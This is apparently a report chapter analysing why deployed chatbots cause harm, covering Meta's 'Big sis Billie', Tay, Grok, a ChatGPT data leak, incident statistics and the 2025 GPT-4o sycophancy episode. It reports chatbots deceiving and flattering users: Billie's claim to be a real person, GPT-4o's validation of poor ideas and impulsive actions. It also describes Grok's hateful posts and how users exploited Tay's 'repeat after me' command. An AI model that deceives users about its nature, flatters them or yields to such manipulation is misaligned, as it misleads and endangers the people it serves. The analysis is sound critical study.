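# Why deployed chatbots cause harm: design choices, deployment choices and the limits of blaming defective code

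## What a deployed chatbot is made of and what the argument claims

A deployed chatbot is a conversational AI product in public use, such as ChatGPT or the AI characters on Facebook Messenger. People use these products for homework, customer service, companionship and personal advice, and some have been harmed while doing so. In many of these cases, the software worked as its makers built it to. Researchers who call such harms *sociotechnical* therefore study how the software, its users and the organisations around it affect one another, whereas an engineer would tend to look first for a defect in the software.

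The death of Thongbue Wongbandue in March 2025 is a case of this kind. Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger he began chatting with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) draws on the chat transcript of about a thousand words. The chatbot flirted with him and proposed a meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied "I'm REAL" and gave him a New York address and a door code. He hurried out after dark to catch a train, fell near a car park and died after three days on life support.

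Nothing in the transcript looks like a malfunction, since the behaviour broke no rule that Meta had written and it recurred. Meta's staff and contractors worked from an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined the chatbot behaviour they should treat as permissible. Horwitz found no restriction in it on bots telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet them. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta personas and saw the same behaviour, including an invitation to a rooftop bar in Manhattan. A missing prohibition is weaker evidence than an instruction, however, and Meta declined to comment on the death or on why it let bots claim to be real people.

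### The parts and who controls them

The word "chatbot" covers several things that different people control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, distinguishes the model from the system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

A chatbot starts as a base model. To make one, a developer feeds billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Programmers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished model answers a question. This makes it harder to say what the model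 was "built to do" than it is with ordinary software.

Further training turns the base model into one that converses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then gives the model prompts, rates the replies with a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company decides how much each signal counts, and those weights shape how the model behaves. The developer controls this stage too, although another firm can sometimes train the model further for its own purposes.

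A system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages, is far quicker to change than the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made ChatGPT too flattering. It changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night as a stopgap, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous model. Often a second company controls the system prompt. A retailer, for example, can add its own customer-service instructions to a model that it did not train. The AI company is then the developer and the retailer is the deployer, whereas Meta was both the developer and the deployer of Billie.

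Instructions from different parties can conflict, so the developer also has to rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company does this in its Model Spec, a public statement of how it wants its models to behave. Some rules are hard limits that neither a deployer nor a user can override, including one that prohibits helping with a bomb. Others are defaults that can be overridden, so a user who asks for a comic insult should generally get one despite a default against abuse.

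Memory carries information from one conversation into later ones. The company decides whether the product has memory and how it works, and the user supplies the contents, perhaps without much thought. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The interface is everything the user sees, and the company running the product designs nearly all of it. On Wongbandue's screen, Billie had a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, with the letters "AI" in smaller type under the name. A notice at the top of the chat disclosed that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it out of view. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the choice of a chat window matters. A search engine returns a list of sources to compare, while a chatbot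 typically returns one fluent, conversational answer, and people give it some of the trust they would give a competent speaker. The paper argues from existing studies and reports no new experiment, but its basic observation that a company could offer the same model in another form is hard to dispute.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent or limit harm, such as refusals, input and output filters, referrals to crisis lines, age checks and human review. Some are trained into the model and others rely on separate software or staff, so the developer and the deployer may each be responsible for some of them. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that less harm results if one fails.

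Companies begin monitoring a chatbot at release, collecting complaints and usage data and adjusting the product in response. OpenAI took about two days after finishing the April 2025 rollout to conclude that something was wrong. Outsiders can do much less monitoring because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated.

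One organisation oversees all of these parts and decides whether to release the product, to whom and with what supervision. The user has the least control, choosing only what to type, a few settings and whether to continue. OpenAI's Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, and OpenAI acknowledges that "safety is much more than model behavior".

### From coal mines to chatbots

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining. In 1949 researchers from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London were studying Britain's newly nationalised pits, where productivity was not keeping up with mechanisation. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that men were leaving in large numbers and absenteeism among the rest averaged 20%. Small groups of miners had once handled the whole cycle of work. Mechanised "longwall" working had split this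 work into single tasks, each done by one man, with supervisors responsible for coordinating them.

Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a different way of working in a new seam, the Haighmoor. The men worked in groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves, with more machinery than the old hand-working groups had ever had. Absenteeism was low, accidents were rare and output was high. Trist concluded that an organisation's results depend on how well its equipment and its social arrangements fit each other, and that studying either alone would miss this. In *Socio-Technical Approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues trace the approach to Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study of the mines.

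The Haighmoor was not a very clean comparison. Better roof control had made a different mining method possible there, so the seam differed from its neighbours in more than its work groups. But it did establish that mechanisation left managers a choice. Engineers had been designing whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require, while people at this pit had organised their work another way and done well.

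The idea does not fit chatbots exactly. The Tavistock researchers cared about output and job satisfaction, and the miners had proposed how to staff the new seam, while a Messenger user has no comparable say. But Trist was already willing to count communications media as sociotechnical because their technical character has far-reaching effects on users, and researchers on algorithms later used the word to discuss harm. In *Sociotechnical Harms*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, described harms that arise from the interplay of technical systems and social factors, and concluded that technical fixes alone cannot remedy them.

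For chatbots and other generative AI, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned this into a scheme for testing. The group, at Google DeepMind, places safety at three layers:

- **Capability** covers the AI system and its technical parts, which evaluators can test in isolation. They might measure how often it produces false statements.
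- **Human interaction** covers what happens when particular people use it for particular ends. Whether a false statement deceives anyone depends on who reads it and how the product presents it, and some effects appear only after repeated use.
- **Systemic impact** covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. Widespread falsehoods may erode trust in shared media, or fact-checking institutions may contain them.

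Capability testing is, in their phrase, "critical, but insufficient", because context determines whether a capability does harm. They borrow this idea from safety engineering, which once assessed each component separately and added up the results. That method fails when software and people interact freely. In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the group surveyed the available tests and found that most examined capability and few examined the other two layers.

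The Billie case fits the scheme with one complication. A tester could easily have run a capability test by asking the chatbot whether it was a real person. But to record "I'm REAL" as a failure, the tester would have needed a rule against that answer, and Meta's standards contained none. Evaluators always judge results against some baseline of what is good or safe enough, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, and someone has to choose that baseline.

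### The argument in four premises

The case against blaming defective code runs as follows.

1. In many prominent incidents the software did what it was built to do.
2. The harm depended on who used the software, how and where.
3. Organisations chose those conditions.
4. Those organisations could have foreseen the harm and had workable alternatives.

Therefore, repairing code or model outputs alone will not prevent such harms.

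"Built to do" needs a definition, because nobody writes a model's replies in advance. The most defensible reading is that the behaviour followed from the organisation's training choices and rules without any part breaking down. Developers anticipate this sort of harm. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed among the risks that an assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions". The definition is harder to apply when training goes to plan but produces behaviour that the company had said it did not want. OpenAI calls that a serious bug, a critic can call it a consequence of the company's choices, and both descriptions may be accurate. The premise also uses "many" and "prominent", which make a much weaker claim than "most" would.

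The Reuters reporter's chats with Billie show how harm depends on the user. Billie made the reporter much the same offers that it had made to Wongbandue, but the reporter knew what Billie was and came to no harm. The difference lay in what each person understood and did next. This does not make Wongbandue responsible, but it means that no one could have distinguished the two situations by testing the replies alone.

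Meta chose only some of the conditions. It put chatbots among people's private messages, gave Billie a check mark, and kept a version of the persona running after deleting the celebrity-linked set that included the original. It did not choose his stroke or the three-month wait for the dementia screening his wife had booked. Weidinger and colleagues observe that interactions of this kind, however complex, are often still within a developer's control. Because this is not always so, the premise needs checking case by case, particularly where one company trained the model and another deployed it.

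The argument needs two premises to assign blame, that the harm was foreseeable and that alternatives existed. Without them, the other premises would only explain how the harm happened. Evidence of foreseeability goes back decades. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the ELIZA chatbot at MIT in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people formed a relationship with a simple program. *Chatbots Are Not People*, published in 2023 by the advocacy group Public Citizen, warned that human-like chatbots could manipulate users, with older people and people with mental illness at greater risk. It listed the features responsible, including first-person pronouns, expressions of emotion and human-looking avatars, and noted that companies able to add these features could also remove them.

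It is harder to establish whether removing them would have worked. By August 2025 New York had passed a law requiring chatbots to disclose, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that they are not human, but Wongbandue's chat did open with a disclosure. A ban on chatbots claiming to be real people looks more promising. His daughter thought it would probably have deterred him, but this can't be tested. Alternatives also have drawbacks. His widow objected to the romance but could see a case for digital companions that help people out of depression.

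The word "alone" in the conclusion is important, as is "only" in the common shorthand that these harms are "not only technical", because the thesis is compatible with technical faults causing harm and technical repairs helping. For example, training the model behind Billie never to pose as a human would have repaired its outputs and might have saved Wongbandue's life. But someone at Meta would first have had to decide that the behaviour was a fault. The check mark, the flirting and the placement among private messages would also have remained, and could still have misled the next confused user in some other way.

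People who make this argument often also claim that firms race to release new capabilities while investing less in preventing harm. Public Citizen wrote of a corporate "rush" in 2023, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing in April 2025. This claim is about motives and budgets across an industry, and it needs separate evidence. All four premises could hold even if it were false, since a company with no rivals and a generous safety budget could still put a flirtatious chatbot in front of a man who could not tell it was a machine.

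## Coding defects, design choices and deployment choices

Checking whether a harmful chatbot did what its makers built it to do requires distinguishing mistakes from decisions. Many incidents involve both, and people use words like "bug" and "failure" for either, so these terms need exact definitions.

- A *coding defect* is a mistake in conventional software that makes it do something other than what its programmers intended.
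- A *design choice* is a decision about what to train a chatbot to do or how its product features should work.
- A *deployment choice* is a decision about who gets the chatbot, for what purpose, in what setting and with what supervision.
- A *model failure* occurs when a trained model does its task badly although the code around it runs as written.
- *Misuse* occurs when someone turns a working system to a harmful purpose that its makers did not intend.

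A model failure differs from a coding defect because it can't be traced to a faulty line of code. When a chatbot invents a court case, no programmer wrote a wrong rule that produced the citation, and nobody decided that it should appear. Lawyers use the term "design defect" differently, for a product whose design is unreasonably dangerous even when the maker follows it exactly.

One way to classify a case is to ask what would have to change to prevent a recurrence. If the cause is a coding defect, an engineer corrects the code so that the product does what everyone at the company already wanted. If it is a design choice, someone has to change their mind about what the product should do. If it is a deployment choice, the company can leave the product unchanged and offer it to different people or assign staff to monitor it. Model failures are hard to classify because more training may fix them,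 but if it doesn't, the company has to avoid using the model for that task. The question often has more than one answer, but asking it at least separates the parts of an incident.

### The ChatGPT data leak

In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the problem to redis-py, an open-source software library.

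ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast data store, so that they didn't have to query the main database for every request. They reached Redis through a shared pool of connections managed by a library called redis-py. Each connection worked like a pair of queues. The server put a request into one queue, took the reply from the other and returned the connection to the pool for the next request. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request, possibly for a different customer, could receive it. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and the server returned an error. Occasionally the type matched, so the server accepted the data and showed a customer someone else's details.

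At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, a server change at OpenAI accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active. This included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else, because a subscriber had to open a particular email or visit a particular account page during those hours.

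This incident is about as close to a pure coding defect as real incidents get. The library's programmers and OpenAI both intended each reply to go to whoever had requested it. The language model played no part, and the same bug could have exposed customers' data at an online shop. After engineers patched the library, OpenAI did not need to reconsider what ChatGPT was for or who should use it.

Even so, OpenAI's own server change set off the leak. The company later added a check that data returned from the store belonged to the user who requested it, which would presumably have caught the problem. Everyone involved would have called the leak an error, although a critic could call the earlier lack of this check a choice about how carefully to guard against errors.

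### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was supposed to pick up habits of speech from the people who talked to it. "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," Microsoft promised on its website, according to Public Radio Tulsa (2016). In less than a day Tay was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

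Part of the trouble was the command "repeat after me", which let anyone make Tay post whatever words came next, as Walker (2016) explained in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a personal blog, gives a timeline in which one user stumbled on the undocumented command at about 16:50 and another posted instructions for it on the forum 4chan five minutes later. According to the blog, the repeated phrases also entered Tay's language system and turned up again in later conversations. A blog is weak evidence of how Microsoft's software worked internally, but the claim fits the design that Microsoft had advertised.

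Walker rightly calls the command "a poorly conceived piece of programming". The fault was in its design, since it returned the words users gave it, as a repeat command should. If Microsoft's staff never meant Tay to add those phrases to its vocabulary, that behaviour would be a coding defect. But fixing it would have left a chatbot that learned from whoever spoke to it, and hostile users could have taught it the same things more slowly.

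It is unclear how well Microsoft had prepared. Chatbot makers usually block words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", and Public Radio Tulsa found that Tay apparently lacked such a safeguard. Peter Lee, writing for Microsoft afterwards, described "a lot of filtering", user studies with diverse groups and stress tests. These accounts could both be accurate if the filters covered other subjects. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay, and those users did misuse it. They could do so because Microsoft had put Tay on a public network, where anyone could teach it and see the results.

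Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that the company should have expected what happened with Tay. They say that software that changes itself in response to the public always has this sort of vulnerability, and that its developers can never be confident about how it will behave. They therefore reject the idea that Tay was an isolated programming error. The three had made similar arguments years before Tay. In 2008 they wrote that ignorance of a program's eventual behaviour did not excuse the people who released it, and in 2011 they added that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

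Some of their remedies are more practical than others. They want people to monitor such software closely, at least for the first 24 hours, and say the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets. That is true only if staff approve each message before it goes out, which would have spoiled a chatbot meant for quick, playful conversation. Their other example is more persuasive. Candid, a social media app, used learning software to score its users' posts and withhold the worst, so the software could learn from human conversation without addressing the public itself. Microsoft could have used a similar method to study how people talk, but it would have had to give up Tay's conversations with the public, which were what made it fun.

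### Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Before Grok's sexualised images caused a separate scandal, xAI had to explain several episodes in which the chatbot's text went badly wrong.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up the theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process for prompt changes. It said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations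 freakout* quotes the explanation at length.

On this account, the software followed its instructions, so there was no coding defect. One person with access made a design choice that xAI had not approved and later disowned, and the company's controls failed to stop it. xAI's remedies addressed those controls. It began publishing Grok's system prompts and, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported, promised further checks to prevent employees from altering the prompt in this way again. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. Two such incidents in about three months are harder to attribute to a rogue employee than one, and they suggest that too many people could change the prompt unchecked.

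Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 are harder to classify. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok was posting unprompted hateful remarks about Jews and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a 1992 video game. xAI then removed the line.

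A few days later, xAI said instead that an update had "unexpectedly" restored "deprecated instructions" (old ones it had retired), which affected Grok for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which parts are removed one at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that the company identified as responsible. They were a description of Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

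If xAI's engineers really had meant those three lines to stay retired, their return was a coding defect by the strict definition, since the software did something its programmers did not intend. But if the same faulty update had restored an old instruction to answer in French, it would have puzzled users for 16 hours without producing anything about Nazis. The update restored the instructions, but their content, which someone at xAI had written, shaped what Grok posted. The ChatGPT leak was different because nobody had written an instruction to show customers each other's details.

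The instructions are also rather mild. Telling a chatbot to be engaging and to match the tone of a conversation is not asking it to praise Hitler, so something about the model must have made it go so far. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who once worked at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than a line in the system prompt. He said that relying on the prompt alone to prevent hateful output would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape", and that a developer that wanted to prevent it would train the model against it, or at least run a separate detector over its posts.

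Messing spoke before xAI named the three lines, and he was referring to the public line that the company had deleted. If xAI described the ablations accurately, they resolve part of his doubt by tying the behaviour to particular instructions. They do not explain why this model responded to those instructions as it did, and outsiders do not know what was in its training data. Musk's comment that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" also points to the model's training as part of the cause. After the posts appeared, X announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which means that either it had no such screen before or the screen had not worked.

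xAI was right that a code change set off the episode, but fixing the code alone would have solved only part of the problem. The company had also trained a model that went to extremes with slight encouragement, and let it post on a public network without an effective check.

### Whether everything is a choice

One objection to treating Grok's update this way is that any software fault could be called a choice, because someone decided to write every line of code. The ChatGPT leak could be too, since OpenAI chose to use redis-py, to share connections between customers and to run without checking whose data came back. No incident could then count against the argument that chatbot harms come from choices, so the argument would explain nothing.

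The objection defeats a loose version of the thesis. A better version counts a decision only if it concerned how the chatbot should behave, who should use it or how closely anyone should supervise it, and if the organisation had another option at the time that would probably have prevented the harm. Letting Tay learn from anonymous strangers meets both conditions. Choosing redis-py does not count, because the decision had nothing to do with how ChatGPT should behave, and another library might have had its own bugs. OpenAI's missing check is a harder case, but it should be counted as part of the defect, because the only purpose of such a check is to catch software that is failing to do what everyone intends.

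With that restriction, evidence can count against the thesis. The ChatGPT leak counts slightly against it, because engineers ended the leak without changing the product's rules, users or supervision. One such case is consistent with a claim about "many" incidents. But if most of the prominent incidents turned out to be like the leak, it would be false that the software usually did what it was built to do. The thesis also rests on the premise that harm depends on context, which would be false if a chatbot did much the same damage regardless of who used it and where.

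The conclusion that repairing code or outputs alone will not prevent these harms can be tested more directly. A company could put a better model into the same product, with the same users and supervision, and see whether the harm went away. If it repeatedly did, organisations would still have made choices, but they would not need to change them to make people safer. Developers often replace their models, so such a test is plausible, but someone would need to measure harm before and after the change while the rest of the product stayed the same.

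### Products that do not work

A simpler explanation of many incidents is that the product doesn't work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that people who debate AI ethics tend to assume deployed systems can do their jobs, when many cannot. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) build on the earlier paper's taxonomy of failures, which they say was drawn from 283 publicly reported incidents and is concerned mainly with engineering.

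This is a serious challenge to the thesis. A company that sells a legal research assistant does not build it to invent cases, and focusing on incentives and institutions may distract from the fact that it does invent them. Better engineering might solve such a problem completely. But someone decided to release the product for a job it could not do, perhaps knowingly or perhaps without checking. Raji and colleagues weaken the premise that the software did what it was built to do, but they still leave much of the responsibility with the organisation.

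In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, identifies six ways in which AI leads to harm. She based them on a close study of more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on press reports. Three are intentional: a developer designs a system to cause harm, a user misuses one, or an attacker subverts one. The other three are unintentional.

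- *AI failures* are errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output.
- *Failures of human oversight* occur when the people who are supposed to check a system do not catch or correct its mistakes.
- *Integration harm* occurs when a system works as intended, with no attack or misuse, but does damage because of the setting in which someone has put it.

Integration harm is the category closest to the sociotechnical thesis. Hoffmann illustrates the mechanism with examples that do not involve chatbots. Starbucks introduced software that matched staffing to predicted customer traffic, and its workers got shifts that changed at short notice and weekly hours that fluctuated. A more accurate forecast would not have given them steadier hours. Chicago police installed a system that detects gunfire by sound. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the earlier number, and officers then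 took longer to reach people who had called 911.

When Hoffmann applied the six categories to a random sample of 200 incidents, however, AI failures were by far the most common, with 89 cases (45%). This is strong evidence against any claim that most AI harm comes from systems that work as intended. Hoffmann allowed more than one mechanism per incident, so some of these cases had other causes too. She reads the figure as a sign that people keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve, which is a criticism of deployment as much as of engineering. She also suspects that the press under-reports integration harm because it is less spectacular.

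A British case that Hoffmann classifies under human oversight shows how hard it is to separate technical from human causes. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sat an English exam for someone else, and over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas because of those results. Better software would have prevented this, but so would a reviewer who questioned why the software was flagging almost every recording.

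### Counting failures in generative AI

Hoffmann's sample covers all kinds of AI, while Li and colleagues studied only generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, a similar collection, and removed incidents that didn't involve generative AI by hand, leaving 499. Two researchers practised coding on a random tenth of these, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. They could give an incident as many failure codes as applied. When it was unclear from a report whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst plausible outcome.

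They sorted the failures by the stage at which each arose:

| Stage | Count | What it mostly contains |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about a model's limits (3) |

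These totals are slightly smaller than the sums of their sub-codes (for use, 301 compared with 308), so they seem to count each incident once. If so, about 60% of the incidents in the collection involve use-related failures and about 24% involve development failures, with some involving both.

The table gives only weak support to the sociotechnical view, even though technical failures are a minority. The thesis is about what organisations chose, whereas use-related failures are largely a matter of what users did. Malicious use in this collection also consists largely of deepfakes, such as fake recordings of executives for fraud or sexual images of people who never consented. Only 219 of the 499 incidents involved systems that produce text, so the count does little to explain why a chatbot flatters someone into a delusion.

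Among people who were using the AI themselves, however, Li and colleagues found that harm was most often associated with development and evaluation failures. The most common single failure was hallucination, in which the system presents something false as fact. People outside the interaction, such as the subjects of deepfakes, suffered mainly from use-related failures. The typical victim of a chatbot is its user, so the results for users are the most relevant here, and they suggest that the model is often the source of harm. Hallucination is not a coding defect, though, because it comes from how a model learns and answers, and a programmer cannot remove it by correcting a line of code.

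Li and colleagues wrote in a preprint that development failures "precipitated" most of the harm to these people. In the published version they changed this to "associated with", which fits the evidence better because press reports seldom establish causes. Several incidents also required two failures at once. When someone submitted invented cases to a court, for example, the researchers recorded both the hallucination and the user's failure to check it, and judged that the harm required both.

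A more basic limitation for this report is that none of the scheme's 14 failure codes covers a product that encourages people to trust it too much or to treat it as a friend. Its "design" group concerns training data and the resources that AI consumes. Meta's decision to give "Big sis Billie" a flirtatious manner would have no natural place in the scheme, and the researchers were unlikely to find many failures of that sort without a code for them.

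### Counting failures that affect children

A newer collection does have such a code. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,331 reported incidents in which someone under 18 suffered harm or plausibly could have. They gave each incident one primary failure code, for the failure most directly involved, and did not count contributing failures. Two team members coded the incidents and settled their differences by discussion.

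The largest group, with 779 incidents, was what the researchers call human, organisational and contextual deployment failures. Misuse followed with 297, then model failures with 196 and privacy failures with 59. The deployment group includes 146 incidents in which the main failure was over-reliance or "misleading anthropomorphic design", meaning that the product seemed more human than it was. It also includes 227 in which an organisation broke rules or regulations. The researchers conclude that harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical".

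That conclusion depends a good deal on one category. More than half of the deployment group, 398 incidents, carry the code "violation of contextual norms". Li and colleagues have a code with almost the same name, "failure to comply with contextual norms", and they place it under development, which is the technical side of their scheme. If one follows their placement and moves all 398 incidents into the model group, the result changes completely:

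| Failure group | As Jiao and colleagues coded it | With contextual-norm cases moved |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 779 (59%) | 381 (29%) |
| Misuse | 297 (22%) | 297 (22%) |
| Model | 196 (15%) | 594 (45%) |
| Privacy | 59 (4%) | 59 (4%) |

Model failures become the largest group, at 45%. By coincidence this is also the share of AI failures in Hoffmann's sample.

Moving every case is too drastic, however, because the two codes mean different things. Li and colleagues apply their code to systems that fail to meet users' expectations, for example by producing gibberish or parroting what people say. Jiao and colleagues apply theirs when someone introduces a system into a setting where it violates expectations about safety, supervision or what is suitable for a child's age. Their example is My AI, the chatbot Snap added to Snapchat in 2023, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered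 to 13-year-olds. They call this a problem of context rather than a model defect.

That example is debatable. A company that puts a general chatbot into an app full of teenagers has made a deployment choice, but a model that discusses unsuitable topics with an account registered to a 13-year-old has arguably also failed at something that training could improve. Some of the 398 incidents probably belong in each group, and only rereading them would show how many. As a rough guide, deployment remains larger than the model group until 292 of the 398, nearly three-quarters, have moved. The ranking that Jiao and colleagues report is therefore fairly robust, but the 59% could easily be much lower.

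The coders did not always agree with each other. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on failure modes before discussion was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions and draw only tentative ones from values between 0.67 and 0.80, so this result is at the bottom of the tentative range. Jiao and colleagues therefore call all their findings about failure modes provisional.

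This may be less damaging than it sounds. Agreement was lowest on whether an incident breached contextual norms or regulations, which both count as deployment, and on whether a use was improper or malicious, which both count as misuse. Those disagreements would not have changed the group totals. The researchers do not report how well coders agreed on the four groups, which would be more useful. Two teams classed similarly named codes differently, one as technical and the other as non-technical, so agreement across schemes may be worse than agreement within one.

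Recording only one failure per incident also hides combinations of failures, which can skew the count in either direction. In 2025 a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues code this as a model failure because the system misidentified the bag. But they consider the mistake ordinary and blame its severity on the school's procedure, which let police respond before anyone had confirmed the alert. The incident is therefore counted only as a model failure, even though deployment contributed to the harm.

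Much of the collection concerns systems other than chatbots, including driverless cars, video recommendations, smart speakers and apps that make sexual images from ordinary photographs. Of the 398 contextual-norm cases, 138 concern the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children. No one has published a separate count for conversational products from either collection, so the percentages describe AI incidents in general.

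They also cover only incidents that became public. About 86% of the incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied come from a monitor run by the OECD. Li and colleagues had rejected that source because software compiles it automatically and it defines an incident more broadly. All three collections depend largely on the press, which favours sudden and shocking events. Journalists rarely report a dependency that grows over months of private conversation until it ends in disaster, so these counts probably understate the harms that the sociotechnical account seems to fit best.

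Technical faults may also be missing from these collections. Li and colleagues observe that companies have little incentive, and generally no duty, to publicise problems they find during development and testing. ChatGPT's leak was hard to miss because it appeared on users' screens. A bug that engineers caught before release, or one that quietly corrupted records, would probably not appear in any of the collections.

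## How training and a launch decision made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Over the weekend users complained that the chatbot was praising almost anything they told it. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI found that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

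The episode is unusually well documented. OpenAI published two explanations soon afterwards. That November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed events for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The flattery came from how OpenAI had trained the model, and it reached the public because the company chose to launch despite some testers' doubts. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions a coding defect.

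### What changed in training

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined the promising ones into a single model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

The feedback came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI turned these clicks into an additional reward signal. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the April changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". ChatGPT's memory feature may have made the sycophancy worse for some users.

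OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a small example with invented numbers shows how such a shift can work. Suppose that a user shares a poor business plan and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on user approval. The flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight, the primary reward carries 1 − *w*, and the combined scores are:

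- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* = 0.8 − 0.5*w*
- flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The two are equal when 0.9*w* = 0.3, so flattery wins once approval carries more than a third of the weight.

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

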